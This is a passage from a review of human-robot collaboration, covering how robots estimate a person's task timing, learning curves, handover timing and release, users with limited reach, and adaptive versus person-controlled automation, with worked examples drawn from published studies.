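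Dynamic controllability is usually the most useful of these, because a robot can observe what has happened so far, including that a person hasn't finished yet, but can't see the future. Suppose a person will finish their current step and be ready for paint in 20 to 60 seconds. The paint can stand for at most 10 seconds before they are ready, and they can wait at most 20 seconds for it. A fixed pouring time would have to be no earlier than 50 seconds, in case the person takes 60, and no later than 40, in case they take 20, which is impossible. But the robot can always meet both limits by pouring as soon as the person finishes, or at 50 seconds if they are still working.

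Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) found that a computer can check for dynamic controllability efficiently. Their method repeatedly combines the limits to derive tighter ones, including conditional waits like the one for the paint. If two limits contradict each other, like the 45 and 10 seconds in the first example, no strategy can guarantee success.

The number of rounds their method needed could grow with the size of the durations. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* removes this dependence by proving that N² + NK + K rounds are enough for a network with N events and K uncontrollable durations. If the limits are still tightening after that, the network isn't dynamically controllable. With 10 events and 3 human steps, the maximum is 133 rounds, whether the planner measures time in seconds or milliseconds.

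The guarantee covers every combination of durations within the stated ranges, so it holds for a person who is quick at one step and slow at the next. It doesn't cover durations outside those ranges, and a range learned from a few attempts is likely to be too narrow. Suppose the robot has seen seven attempts, all between 28 and 32 seconds. If the person's times vary independently and their pace isn't changing, the eighth attempt has a 25 percent chance of being the fastest or slowest so far. The robot would need to see 39 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent for the next one.

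### Waiting and idle time

If the robot can't be sure of a range, it can plan from probabilities. Suppose a person's times follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of σ. The robot's best fixed plan is to arrive at 32.5 seconds, which centres the 5-second window on the mean. It then arrives within the window with probability 2Φ(2.5/σ) − 1.

| Standard deviation of the person's times | Chance of arriving within the window |
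|---|---|
| 1 second | 99% |
| 2 seconds | 79% |
| 3 seconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 20% |

*Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration* assigns a penalty to each waiting time instead of setting a strict window. A strict window is often unrealistic, since arriving 6 seconds late is only slightly worse than arriving 5 seconds late. The planner predicts when a person will reach each part of an assembly task and chooses the robot actions with the lowest expected penalty.

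In the fetch example, suppose the robot may now arrive early and stand aside, and a second of the person's time counts four times as much as a second of the robot's. Arriving slightly later makes the person wait longer if they have already finished, but shortens the robot's wait if they haven't. The two effects balance when the person has a 20 percent chance of having finished, because 4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8. If the mean is 30 seconds and σ is 5 seconds, the robot should therefore arrive at 25.8 seconds. The person then waits 0.6 seconds on average and the robot 4.8. If the robot arrived at 30 seconds instead, each would wait 2 seconds, and the weighted total would rise from 7 to 10 seconds.

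These waits are proportional to σ. If the robot could predict the person's time with a standard deviation of 1 second instead of 5, it could cut both waits by four-fifths.

Idle time is the time someone spends waiting for their partner. Researchers use it as one measure of fluency, which is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) tested whether a robot could make teamwork more fluent by acting before it knew what the person needed. In their simulated factory, a person brings the parts of a cart to a workbench, and the robot fetches the tools to join them. A reactive robot waits to see the parts before it fetches a tool. The anticipatory robot learns which tool is usually needed next and compares the expected time of fetching it early with the expected time of waiting.

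If fetching a tool early saves 20 seconds when the robot guesses correctly and wastes 40 when it doesn't, the trip is worthwhile only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. In one of Hoffman and Breazeal's calculations, a simulated person always brought the same part next. The robot did best by waiting in the first four trials and fetching the welder early from the fifth. In another case, swapping one tool for another in advance was still not worthwhile after 31 consistent trials, because a wrong choice would have wasted so much time.

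The time lost by waiting also depends on how long the person will take to bring the next part, which the robot can only estimate. A higher estimate makes waiting look worse, so the robot acts on weaker evidence. Hoffman and Breazeal used the same value throughout these calculations, so the robot learned what the person would do next but not how fast they worked.

With untrained participants, the anticipatory robot produced faster best runs than the reactive one, but the difference in average speed could have been due to chance. People rated the anticipatory robot as more committed to the team and thought it contributed more to the team's fluency. The two groups differed in the delay between the person's action and the robot's, and in how long both moved at the same time, but not significantly in how long the person was idle. Perhaps people fetched another part during the delay instead of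 standing still.

Idle time can also be low in a team that works badly. Someone who expects the robot to be late may slow down, which removes the wait without getting the job done sooner. Low idle time can even be a burden on the person if the robot is always ready and leaves them no pause. Hoffman and Breazeal found in a later study, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, that anticipation made the team more efficient and fluent, but people who worked with the anticipatory robot blamed and belittled themselves more. Perhaps such a robot makes it more obvious when the person is the slower partner.

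### Learning curves

A new worker gets faster with practice, so an average of their past times will usually overestimate how long they take next. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, model the expected duration of a task as

y = c + ke^(−bi),

where i is the number of times the person has done the task before. The person eventually settles at c seconds, takes k seconds longer than that on the first attempt, and improves faster if b is larger.

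Suppose Ana has c = 90, k = 60 and b = 0.5 for some task, while Ben has c = 120, k = 10 and the same b. Their expected times in seconds are:

| Attempt | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 130 |
| Second | 126 | 126 |
| Third | 112 | 124 |
| Fourth | 103 | 122 |
| Fifth | 98 | 121 |

A scheduler that always picks whoever should be faster on the next attempt will start with Ben. Each attempt makes him a little faster, while Ana's next attempt remains her first, at 150 seconds. The scheduler therefore never chooses her, although she would take 590 seconds over five attempts and he would take 623. It needs to plan beyond the next attempt, and it can't measure how quickly Ana improves without letting her practise.

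To get a starting estimate, Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay had 20 people assemble six LEGO kits five times each. Average times fell roughly as the formula predicts. The researchers also assumed that, for each kit and attempt, different people's times follow a bell curve, and a statistical test rejected this in one of 30 cases. But with only 20 people and a correction for making 30 tests, the test could easily have missed a tail of slow attempts like the one in pilots' response times.

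The scheduler starts with the population's learning curve and adjusts it for each person with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. If the predicted time for a task is 120 seconds and the person takes 100, they may have learned faster than expected or just had a good attempt, so the filter moves the estimate only part of the way towards the new evidence. It makes a larger adjustment when the old estimate is uncertain and a smaller one when individual attempts vary a lot.

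With 50 simulated newcomers, individual estimates reduced the median error from 24.7 to 19.0 seconds. The average improvement was larger, 13.7 seconds, because the population curve was very inaccurate for some newcomers. Individual estimates therefore seem to help most with unusual people, for whom a standard allowance is least accurate.

The scheduler also leaves a safety margin before each deadline. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent risk of missing at least one deadline in a schedule with 20 tasks and 4 deadlines. If it divided the risk equally among the tasks, each could have only a 0.25 percent risk, which requires a margin of 2.8 standard deviations. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay instead divide the risk among the deadlines, so each gets 1.25 percent and the margin falls to 2.2 standard deviations.

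### Exploring and exploiting

To learn about someone like Ana, a scheduler has to explore by giving people tasks that may not suit them. Exploiting means using what it already knows to finish sooner. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay combine these aims by minimising

makespan + λ × imbalance,

where makespan is the time until the last task is done, and imbalance measures how unequally the team members have practised each task. A larger λ makes the scheduler share out experience more evenly. When λ is zero, it cares only about speed, which can also lead to an unfair division of work.

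Ninety people took part in a test of three versions of the scheduler. In each session, two people built LEGO kits for five rounds while a researcher-controlled robot fetched the parts. One version explored throughout, one only exploited, and an "annealed" version explored in the first half of the session and exploited in the second.

The researchers measured how much the makespan fell between the first round and the last. The constant explorer and the pure exploiter improved significantly more than the annealed scheduler. The constant explorer improved most, but the researchers report no significant difference between it and the pure exploiter. People rated teamwork as more fluent with the explorer than with the exploiter, but differences in trust could have been due to chance.

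Surprisingly, the annealed scheduler did worst, even though it had the chance to use what it had learned. Five rounds may have been too few for that learning to help. All the teams also had practice, and none kept a fixed schedule for comparison, so it's unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from estimating individuals. The robot also explained itself differently when exploring, telling people that it was going to mix things up and see how they did, which may have affected their ratings.

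The journal version, *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020), reports that people finished tasks fastest and gave their highest ratings of how well they worked with the robot when the robot explored more. This is a reason to vary people's tasks, but the variety itself could have helped, even if the scheduler learned little from it.

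### Pace and personal space

An efficient schedule can still bring a robot's arm uncomfortably close to a person's. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) therefore estimate both how long a person takes and where that person moves. They model the person's time for each task as a bell curve and update its mean and spread after every round.

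In one painting task, the person opens a vice and then secures a workpiece, while the robot mixes paint from trays on the left and right. The robot has to choose which tray to use first before it sees which hand the person uses for the workpiece. In one demonstration, the planner heavily penalized getting close to the person. At first, the robot stood still while the person secured the piece. After several rounds, it had learned that the person used their left hand, so it no longer needed to wait and mixed the left-hand paint earlier, while the person was still at the vice.

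Thirty-two people then did seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. Learning how long they took significantly reduced the time penalty, and learning where they moved reduced the penalty for getting close. People significantly preferred the versions that learned where they moved, but Cuellar and colleagues report no similar preference for those that learned how long they took. People may notice a robot arm in their way more readily than a few saved seconds.

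The test of pace was also fairly easy. The researchers had trained half of the participants to brush paint quickly and half to brush it slowly, so the difference was clear. Brushing was the only task that both the person and the robot could do, so the system mainly had to learn which of them was faster at it. People's natural speeds may differ less and change more from round to round.

### When pace changes during a shift

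A learning curve can only fall, so it can't represent someone who slows down towards the end of a shift. If the scheduler fits such a curve to a tired person's times, it may treat them as permanently slower and allow too much time the next morning. Cuellar and colleagues also assume that a person's behaviour stays consistent, and name fatigue as a limitation. One remedy would be to keep separate estimates of the person's usual pace and how far today's pace departs from it.

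If fatigue makes each of the person's steps in the fetch example take 20 percent longer, the person who took 28 to 32 seconds now takes 33.6 to 38.4, and a robot that still starts at 17 seconds arrives up to 6.4 seconds too early. After the cue, the person now needs 14.4 to 19.2 seconds instead of 12 to 16, so a robot that still sets off one second after the cue arrives at most 3.2 seconds too early. The cue halves the largest error because the robot has to predict only how long the last part of the person's work will take.

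*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) recommends combining an estimate from past experience with monitoring during the task. It describes a robot that feeds an assembly line and adjusts its speed to different workers and tasks, partly to keep workers from feeling overloaded. It also describes a planner, ROXANNE, that bases a task's expected duration and variability on the worker's experience.

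The robot's choices can affect a person's pace too. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes a method that learns an expected duration for each worker and task, along with "synergy" terms for how well two tasks go together when a person and a robot do them at the same time. Without these terms, a planner might blame a delay on a slow worker when the cause was a badly chosen pair of tasks.

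Some planners, like the robot that reads muscle activity, give the robot more of the work when a person tires. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that estimates physical wear from a person's posture and how long they hold it. A planner may be able to use that estimate to protect the person's back, but not to predict how much they will slow down.

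*Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) measures how strained people feel over repeated periods of work and rest. It notes that conventional planners often treat human performance as constant over time. Its models are meant to inform future schedulers, which would still need a way to relate strain to a person's pace, because someone who feels tired may keep up their speed by trying harder, at least for a while.

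Merlo and colleagues' own system relies less on such predictions. It leaves the person free to choose what to do, uses a camera to see which object they are handling, and keeps the robot away from conflicting tasks, such as reaching for the same screwdriver. In a study with 14 people, the system made collaboration engaging without increasing the workload they reported. But it tracks what the person is doing rather than how fast they do it, so it doesn't time the robot's movements to deliver a part just as the person needs it.

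## Matching the receiver's pace when a robot hands over an object

During a handover, which takes only a few seconds, a robot has to judge where the person can reach, when they will be ready and whether they have a firm hold on the object. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes two processes in a handover: the partners move close enough to pass the object, and they exchange the information that guides the transfer.

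### What the robot has to estimate

Researchers often divide a handover into three phases, which *Visual Proactivity* (2026) lists as carrying, signalling and transfer. A finer division shows more clearly what the robot needs to know about the receiver.

| Phase | What the robot has to estimate | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Where the person can comfortably reach, and whether they are free | Posture, body size, what their hands are doing |
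| Signal | Whether they have noticed the object and want it now | Gaze, speech |
| Reach | Where their hand will be, and when | Speed and direction of the arm |
| Transfer of load | Whether they can take the weight | Force on the gripper |
| Release | Whether they would keep hold if the robot let go | Their response to a pull or a small movement |

When people hand things to each other, the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing, according to research cited in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers* (Leusmann, Felder and colleagues, 2025). A robot giver therefore has to follow the receiver's timing. Non-verbal signals such as gaze come about 1.2 seconds before the handover, so a robot that takes longer than that to extend its arm will be late unless it starts before the signal.

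The receiver may also be moving. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people so that it could adjust its arm to the receiver's movements. In their user studies, the robot's handovers were faster and more comfortable than ones designed for a receiver standing still. The robot in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) looks at the receiver's grip and turns the object to suit both that grip and the next task, such as drinking from a mug.

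### Unloading a dish rack

In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015) first watched how people adjust to a slower partner. In eight pairs, one person took plates and cups from a dish rack and handed them to the other, who put them on a shelf. In one version of the task, the receiver also had to match a pattern on each item to a place on the shelf, which slowed them down.

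The givers slowed down too and, if that wasn't enough, they waited. They waited 79 times in 96 trials with the slower receivers. In 35 of these cases they held the next plate close to their own body, in 24 they hadn't yet reached for it, and in 17 they had reached for it but not picked it up. They held it out to a receiver who was still busy only 3 times.

Huang and colleagues built a robot that does the same. A camera tracks the receiver's joints, and a program infers what the receiver is doing from the speed of the hand, the extension of the arm and the hand's distance from the midpoint between the partners. The program finds the 35 most similar moments in the recordings of people and picks the most common activity among them. It was right 85 percent of the time for pairs whose recordings it hadn't trained on. If the receiver has spent at least 1.36 seconds carrying or placing an item,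 the robot slows down, and it stops when it reaches its waiting position.

The 1.36 seconds is the average time that receivers without the extra task took to carry and place an item. The robot therefore watches each receiver but compares them all with the same average. It doesn't learn that a particular receiver usually takes ten seconds, so it has to find this out again with every plate.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 35 then unloaded dishes with three versions of the robot:

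- The proactive robot fetched the next item at once and held it out, whether or not the person was ready.
- The reactive robot waited until the person had finished before it fetched the next item.
- The adaptive robot slowed down and waited as the human givers had.

Each person used every version twice. In the easier condition, they only put six items on a shelf. In the harder one, they also solved an arithmetic problem attached to each item, such as 7 × 2 − 2 + 6 ÷ 3 − 9 + 2 × 8 ÷ 4, and put the item in the place that matched the answer.

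Huang and colleagues found no significant differences between the robots in the easier condition. In the harder condition, teams with the proactive robot finished fastest and spent the least time idle. The adaptive robot came next, and the reactive robot was slowest. But participants rated the proactive robot as less fluent, intelligent, aware and patient than the other two, which they rated about equally. One participant was still working on a sum when the next plate arrived and found this "stressful". Another thought the reactive robot was "almost too slow".

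A calculation with made-up times shows why the choice matters mainly when the receiver is slow. Suppose the robot needs 12 seconds to fetch an item and 3 more to hold it out. The table gives the time from one handover to the next, including for a robot that always waits with the item close to its body.

| Robot | Person needs 3 seconds per item | Person needs 30 seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches and holds out at once | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
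| Fetches at once, holds out when the person is free | 15 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fetches when the person is free | 18 seconds | 45 seconds |

With the slow receiver, waiting before holding out the item adds 3 seconds, and waiting before fetching it adds 15. Huang and colleagues' adaptive robot was less efficient than the one in the middle row because it chose where to wait at random, with probabilities based on the human givers, and so sometimes waited before fetching anything. A robot that always fetched the next item early might keep most of the proactive robot's speed while putting less pressure on the person.

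The receivers in these experiments were slow because they were busy. Someone whose arm moves slowly might prefer the robot to hold the object out early and keep it still, so they can start reaching when they are ready.

### How quickly to respond

*Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* (Pan, Knoop and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people want a robot to respond as fast as it can. Eighteen Disney employees handed a large ring to a robot with a bear's head, and the robot then handed it back. The robot responded after 0.03, 0.25 or 0.75 seconds and moved at one of three speeds. Participants rated its warmth, its competence and how uncomfortable it made them.

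The 0.25-second delay, close to human reaction time, had the best average for warmth and, narrowly, for comfort. According to the paper's text, the shortest delay made people more uncomfortable and the longest made the robot seem less warm, but the averages in its table show the reverse, so it is unclear what people disliked about each. Both effects were small, about a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The fastest arm movements, which were slightly faster on average than the participants' own, caused more discomfort than the slowest. Neither delay nor speed significantly affected perceived competence.

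When the robot was the giver, the delay applied to its release, so it held the ring for up to 0.75 seconds after detecting the person's pull. Participants rated the exchange as a whole, so their ratings don't distinguish a late start from a late release. Pan and colleagues didn't report whether people who react more slowly prefer a slower robot.

Earlier research found that people receiving objects from robots preferred a response time of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds. Leusmann and colleagues found a much longer preferred time when the robot was the receiver. Twenty people handed it a bottle 800 times in all and rated whether it had started to move too early or too late. The best time was 3.38 seconds after a chime that told them to begin. The two results are hard to compare because the 3.38 seconds includes the time people took to pick up the bottle. The robot's timing explained only 28 percent of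 the variation in ratings, so a single preferred time may hide differences between people.

### When to let go

Many robots let go when they detect an upward pull, but a hand that brushes the object from below can produce the same force. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, have the robot move the object slightly up and down and measure the resistance. A firm grip resists both movements, while a hand touching the object from below resists only the downward one. The robot lets go when its model predicts, with 99 percent confidence, that the person can support half the object's weight and push with half a newton (about the weight of a 50-gram object) in either direction.

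Twelve blindfolded people each took ten objects from the robot with this method and with two simpler ones. The blindfolds made it harder for them to compensate for the robot's mistakes.

| When the robot let go | Firm grasp at release | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After probing for a firm grip | 97.5% | 34.6 | 63.5 |
| When the force passed 1 newton | 67.5% | 28.9 | 67.9 |
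| When the person took most of the weight | 65.0% | 39.3 | 56.5 |

The 1-newton robot often let go at the first touch. The robot that waited for the person to take the weight let go of light objects too soon and sometimes never released heavy ones. It implicitly modeled the receiver as someone who would lift the object and was strong enough to do so. For example, it released a half-kilogram bottle only when the person pulled up with about 3.9 newtons, or 80 percent of the bottle's weight. Someone with weak arms might grip the bottle securely and still not pull that hard.

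People rated the 1-newton robot slightly better than the probing one, even though it let go too early in about a third of handovers. Li, Shao and Hsu consider the ratings comparable, but one participant complained that the probing robot sometimes "takes too long to check". A short delay is probably worth it for a cup of hot tea, but less so for a toothbrush. The right rule for letting go may also change with practice, since *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) found that people changed how they took objects during a user study.

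### Receivers with limited reach

Most of these participants were young adults, and the researchers don't report that any had trouble moving their arms. In *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, Choi, Chen and colleagues (2009) tested a robot with eight patients aged 37 to 70 from a clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move. The robot brought each patient a phone, a medicine bottle and a TV remote. It attempted 72 handovers and 72 deliveries to a table beside the person, and completed 78 percent of the handovers and 97 percent of the table deliveries.

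Of the 16 failed handovers, one was due to a sensor fault. In the other 15, the robot chose a handover point it couldn't reach after detecting part of the person's body closer than expected. These included all nine handovers to a man with a large midsection. The robot succeeded in 89 percent of its handovers to the other seven participants, who also had nine each. No handover failed because the person was too slow or too weak. The robot's assumptions about body size and posture mattered more here than any estimate of speed. Once the robot had held out the object and asked the person to take it, they needed only 1.2 seconds on average, out of a total delivery time of 135 seconds.

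Four people preferred handovers, which required less arm movement. The other four preferred picking the object up from the table, where they could choose when and how to take it, and several slid a hand along the surface to reach it. Choi and colleagues excluded people with severe arm impairments, so the results may not apply to those who need the most help.

*Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) presents a handover method for people who can't reach far. The robot avoids gripping the part of the object that the person will use, stays at least 5 centimetres from their hand and face, and then minimises how far their hand has to move. The researchers showed 259 people videos of this method and two others, in which the robot held the object 75 or 50 centimetres from the person's body. In the 50-centimetre version, the robot also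 took the person's next task into account when it gripped the object. Participants identified their own arm mobility from animations and chose the method they preferred.

| Arm mobility | People | 75 cm away | 50 cm away | Close to the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 179 | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| Medium to high | 27 | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Low to medium | 18 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 35 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

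By our calculation, using the most popular method, 50 centimetres, for everyone would match the preferences of 62 percent of all participants but only 16 percent of those with low mobility. If the robot asked about mobility and used the close handover for the two lower-mobility groups, it would match the preferences of 73 percent of participants overall and 81 percent of those with low mobility. A single question could help considerably, and the robot wouldn't have to infer mobility from how the person moved. But the participants only watched videos, and they might feel differently about a real robot arm close to their hand.

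The easiest reach for a receiver depends on which joint is limited, and isn't always the shortest. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) compares a handover that minimises hand movement with one that accounts for a blocked wrist. In one test, a participant wore a rigid link that stopped their wrist from bending. When the robot minimised hand movement, they reached out too far and had to pull back. When it accounted for the wrist, they only had to extend their arm slightly. Across the tests, accounting for the limitation significantly reduced how much people's other joints had to compensate, and participants preferred it. A healthy person with a blocked wrist may move differently from someone who has lived with an impairment for years. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026) proposes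 using handovers themselves to assess what a person's arm can do.

### Letting people rank handovers

People with the same reach may still want different handovers. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 14 people aged 19 to 32 teach a robot arm how to pass them a marker, a cup or a spoon. The robot showed three movements at a time, the person ranked them, and the robot used the ranking to choose the next three.

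A person can easily rank very different movements, but may see little improvement from one round to the next. If the robot shows only small variations on the best movement so far, the quality improves but the options are hard to tell apart. Dennler and colleagues' method generates many promising movements, sorts them into three clusters and shows the person the movement at the centre of each.

Participants preferred this method to the two it combines. On a scale from 0 to 8, they gave it 5.18 for how well the robot adapted, compared with 4.69 and 4.48 for the others. These figures combine the handovers with the gestures, so they don't show how much the method helped with handovers alone. Every handover movement lasted exactly 9 seconds, so people could change the path and how the speed varied along it, but they couldn't teach the robot to finish sooner.

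### From one handover to a longer job

The exact times in these studies are unlikely to apply to longer work. A quarter of a second matters when two people are holding the same cup but makes little difference to a two-minute assembly step. Huang and colleagues also warn that their parameters may not suit other tasks. The advantage of preparing early and waiting to present the result should carry over better, because it applies whenever the robot can prepare while the person is working.

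How people would feel about a proactive robot after a whole shift is less clear. They might get used to it, or the pressure might build up, especially if they blame themselves for being slow, as some of Hoffman and Breazeal's participants did. Researchers also learn little about fatigue from a session of less than an hour. In longer tasks, the robot also gets feedback more slowly. It finds out within seconds whether someone has taken a cup, but it must wait two minutes to check a prediction that a step will take two minutes.

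*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) studies handovers as part of a larger shared activity and notes that few adaptive robots use social cues beyond the position of the hand. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the recordings can be used to train a future robot on how a human operator coordinates handovers, but they don't show whether a robot could coordinate them alone.

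In longer work, the receiver is also more likely to be in the middle of something else. Phan and Cosgun (2025), in *Hand Over or Place On The Table?*, had a robot deliver objects to 15 people who were playing a typing game. Handovers made their typing worse, and all 15 preferred the robot to put the object on the table. The ALS patients had been evenly divided, partly because the table required more arm movement. This drawback is small for people who can reach the table easily, and they can finish what they are doing before picking up the object.

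## Letting people set the pace and divide the work

A robot that puts an object on a table doesn't need to predict when the person will be free, because the person can pick it up at any time. Designers can do the same for a whole job by letting the person decide when each step starts, who does it and when to ask for help. The AI then has less to predict, and its mistakes about the person do less harm.

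The best argument for this is that people know things about themselves that an AI can't easily observe. Someone with a bad shoulder knows in the morning whether it hurts, while a robot has to work this out from the boxes they leave in the hall. In the earlier game, relying on the person earns 8 points if they can lift the box and 1 if they can't, while working alone earns 5. If the person can lift it on 60 percent of days and the robot can't tell which, relying on them every day earns 5.2 points on average. If the person says each morning whether they can lift it, the robot can work alone on the days they can't, and the average rises to 6.8.

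They don't have to judge themselves very well, either. If they are right with probability a, the average is 3.4 + 3.4a, which is more than 5.2 once a is above about 53 percent.

People also seem to care who decides to delegate a task. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues, who found that people felt more satisfied and more in control when they made that choice themselves. Delegation started by the system could provoke reactance, the urge to resist a loss of freedom.

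This calculation leaves out the effort of deciding. A person who is right 90 percent of the time raises the average from 5.2 to about 6.5. If the attention each decision takes is worth more than that 1.3-point gain, the team would do better with a fixed rule.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Researchers who study pilots and drone operators call automation adaptable if the person changes its share of the work, and adaptive if it changes its own share based on its estimate of the person. An autopilot that the pilot switches on is adaptable, while one that took over when the pilot seemed overloaded would be adaptive.

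An adaptive system needs a trigger, and Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues describe several in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. The simplest is an event, such as the start of a particular phase of a mission. Designers can plan for events in advance, but an event triggers the same change for everyone, however well they are coping. A system can instead measure the person's performance, predict it from a model of how they work, or monitor physiological signals such as brain activity and heart rate. The advantage of physiological signals is that a system can record them continuously, even when someone is thinking hard but doing little that is visible.

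### Delegating with a playbook

Adaptable automation would save people little work if they had to control every detail. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) therefore proposes delegation interfaces, which let a person instruct automation in as much or as little detail as they like, much as a manager instructs staff. The interfaces are modeled on a sports team's playbook. When the coach calls a play, the players already know roughly what it involves and work out the rest.

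In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller gives the example of a program that plans drone missions. The operator picks a type of mission, such as putting an airfield out of action, then marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The program can complete the plan from there because its model of such a mission includes flying in, attacking and flying out. An operator who wants more control can also choose the aircraft, the formation or the route. If the instructions can't be followed, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's range, the program reports the problem.

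Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction. The examples here apply them to a household robot.

| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Have the hall clear by noon |
| A plan | Carry the boxes upstairs, then sweep the floor |
| Something to avoid | Stay out of the study |
| Something to include | Put the heavy boxes in the back bedroom |
| Priorities | Being quiet matters more than being quick |

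A person can use any of these without revealing what they can do. Someone who can't lift boxes can tell the robot to carry them all and doesn't have to explain why.

However, delegation requires the person to have an accurate model of the automation. Miller says a supervisor must know the subordinate's abilities and limits, and give closer instructions where these are in doubt. A person who overestimates a robot can make the same harmful mistake as an AI that overestimates a person.

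In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested delegation in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could call automated plays, set each robot's route by hand, or do both. The flexible interface improved performance.

### The cost of managing the automation

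People often need help most when they can least spare the attention to ask for it. Bailey and colleagues tested whether this makes adaptable automation a burden. Students did three flight-like tasks at once: tracking a moving target with a joystick, managing a set of tanks, and watching for failures in an automated system. The adaptable automation could take over only the tracking.

In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants wore sensors that measured their brain activity. The system estimated their engagement from the strength of beta waves relative to alpha and theta waves, and switched the tracking between manual and automatic to keep that engagement steady. Each of the other participants received the same schedule of switches as someone in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity.

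The brain-triggered system did not significantly improve performance over the borrowed schedule. But participants prone to complacency about automation better understood what was going on when the system responded to their own brain activity.

In the second experiment, half of another 40 participants could press the space bar to hand the tracking to the automation for 10 seconds. The other half again got the automation on someone else's schedule. Participants who controlled the automation rated their workload at 73.5, versus 60.5 for the others, and their error in managing the tanks was about 43 percent larger. Both groups got the same help at the same times, so the extra burden probably came from having to decide when to ask for it.

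Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that workload was about 20 percent lower with the brain trigger than with the space bar, but performance did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that adaptive automation helps, but not that accurate estimates of the individual do. In the first experiment, a schedule that wasn't based on the participant's own brain activity worked about as well. The brain trigger may have reduced workload just by sparing people a decision, and a fixed timetable might have done the same.

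The space bar was also a crude control, because each press gave a fixed 10 seconds of help. Most participants had the tracking on automatic only about 7 percent of the time. Those who used the space bar most tracked worst. Bailey and colleagues suggest that asking for help distracted them, but people who were already struggling also had more reason to ask.

Wilson and Russell's *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007) provides better evidence for fitting help to the individual. While people operated simulated drones, a neural network detected high workload from their physiological signals, and the system then helped them. The researchers set the difficulty level that counted as high either separately for each operator or from the group's average.

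Operators performed better with help triggered in this way than with no help or help at random times. The improvement was larger with individual thresholds than with the group threshold. This makes sense if operators become overloaded at different points, because an average threshold will trigger help too late for some and too early for others. But these comparisons don't show whether the operators would have done just as well by asking for help themselves.

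A more recent system, described in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), learned from physiological data when to automate. Participants doing a similar set of tasks rated it better than two alternatives for trust, workload and fluency.

People may also differ in how well they choose their own level of automation. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) examines how the level people prefer depends on their ability to control their attention. If the people who most need help are also the worst at choosing when to get it, they will benefit least from being given the choice.

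### How often the person has to decide

Bailey and colleagues' result conflicts with a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, a researcher on human–automation interaction. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), Calhoun concluded that people tend to prefer adaptable automation, and that it can improve performance and reduce perceived workload. But Calhoun also found that publications on adaptive automation outnumber those on adaptable automation by ten to one, according to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025).

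*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* also describes an experiment in which 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. For 10 of them, the robot always moved at 65 percent of its top speed. Another 11 could press buttons to choose 30, 65 or 100 percent. For the remaining six, the robot adjusted its own speed to the person's distance, moving at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away and stopping when they came within 25.

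| Who set the speed | Average time per gearbox | Average rating of task demands |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed at 65%) | 446 seconds | 1.70 |
| The person | 381 seconds | 2.52 |
| The robot | 320 seconds | 1.83 |

The fixed-speed robot was bound to be slower than one that could run at full speed, so the times are weak evidence about who should be in control. The robot that set its own speed responded only to distance, so it would have treated a novice and an expert alike if they stood in the same place.

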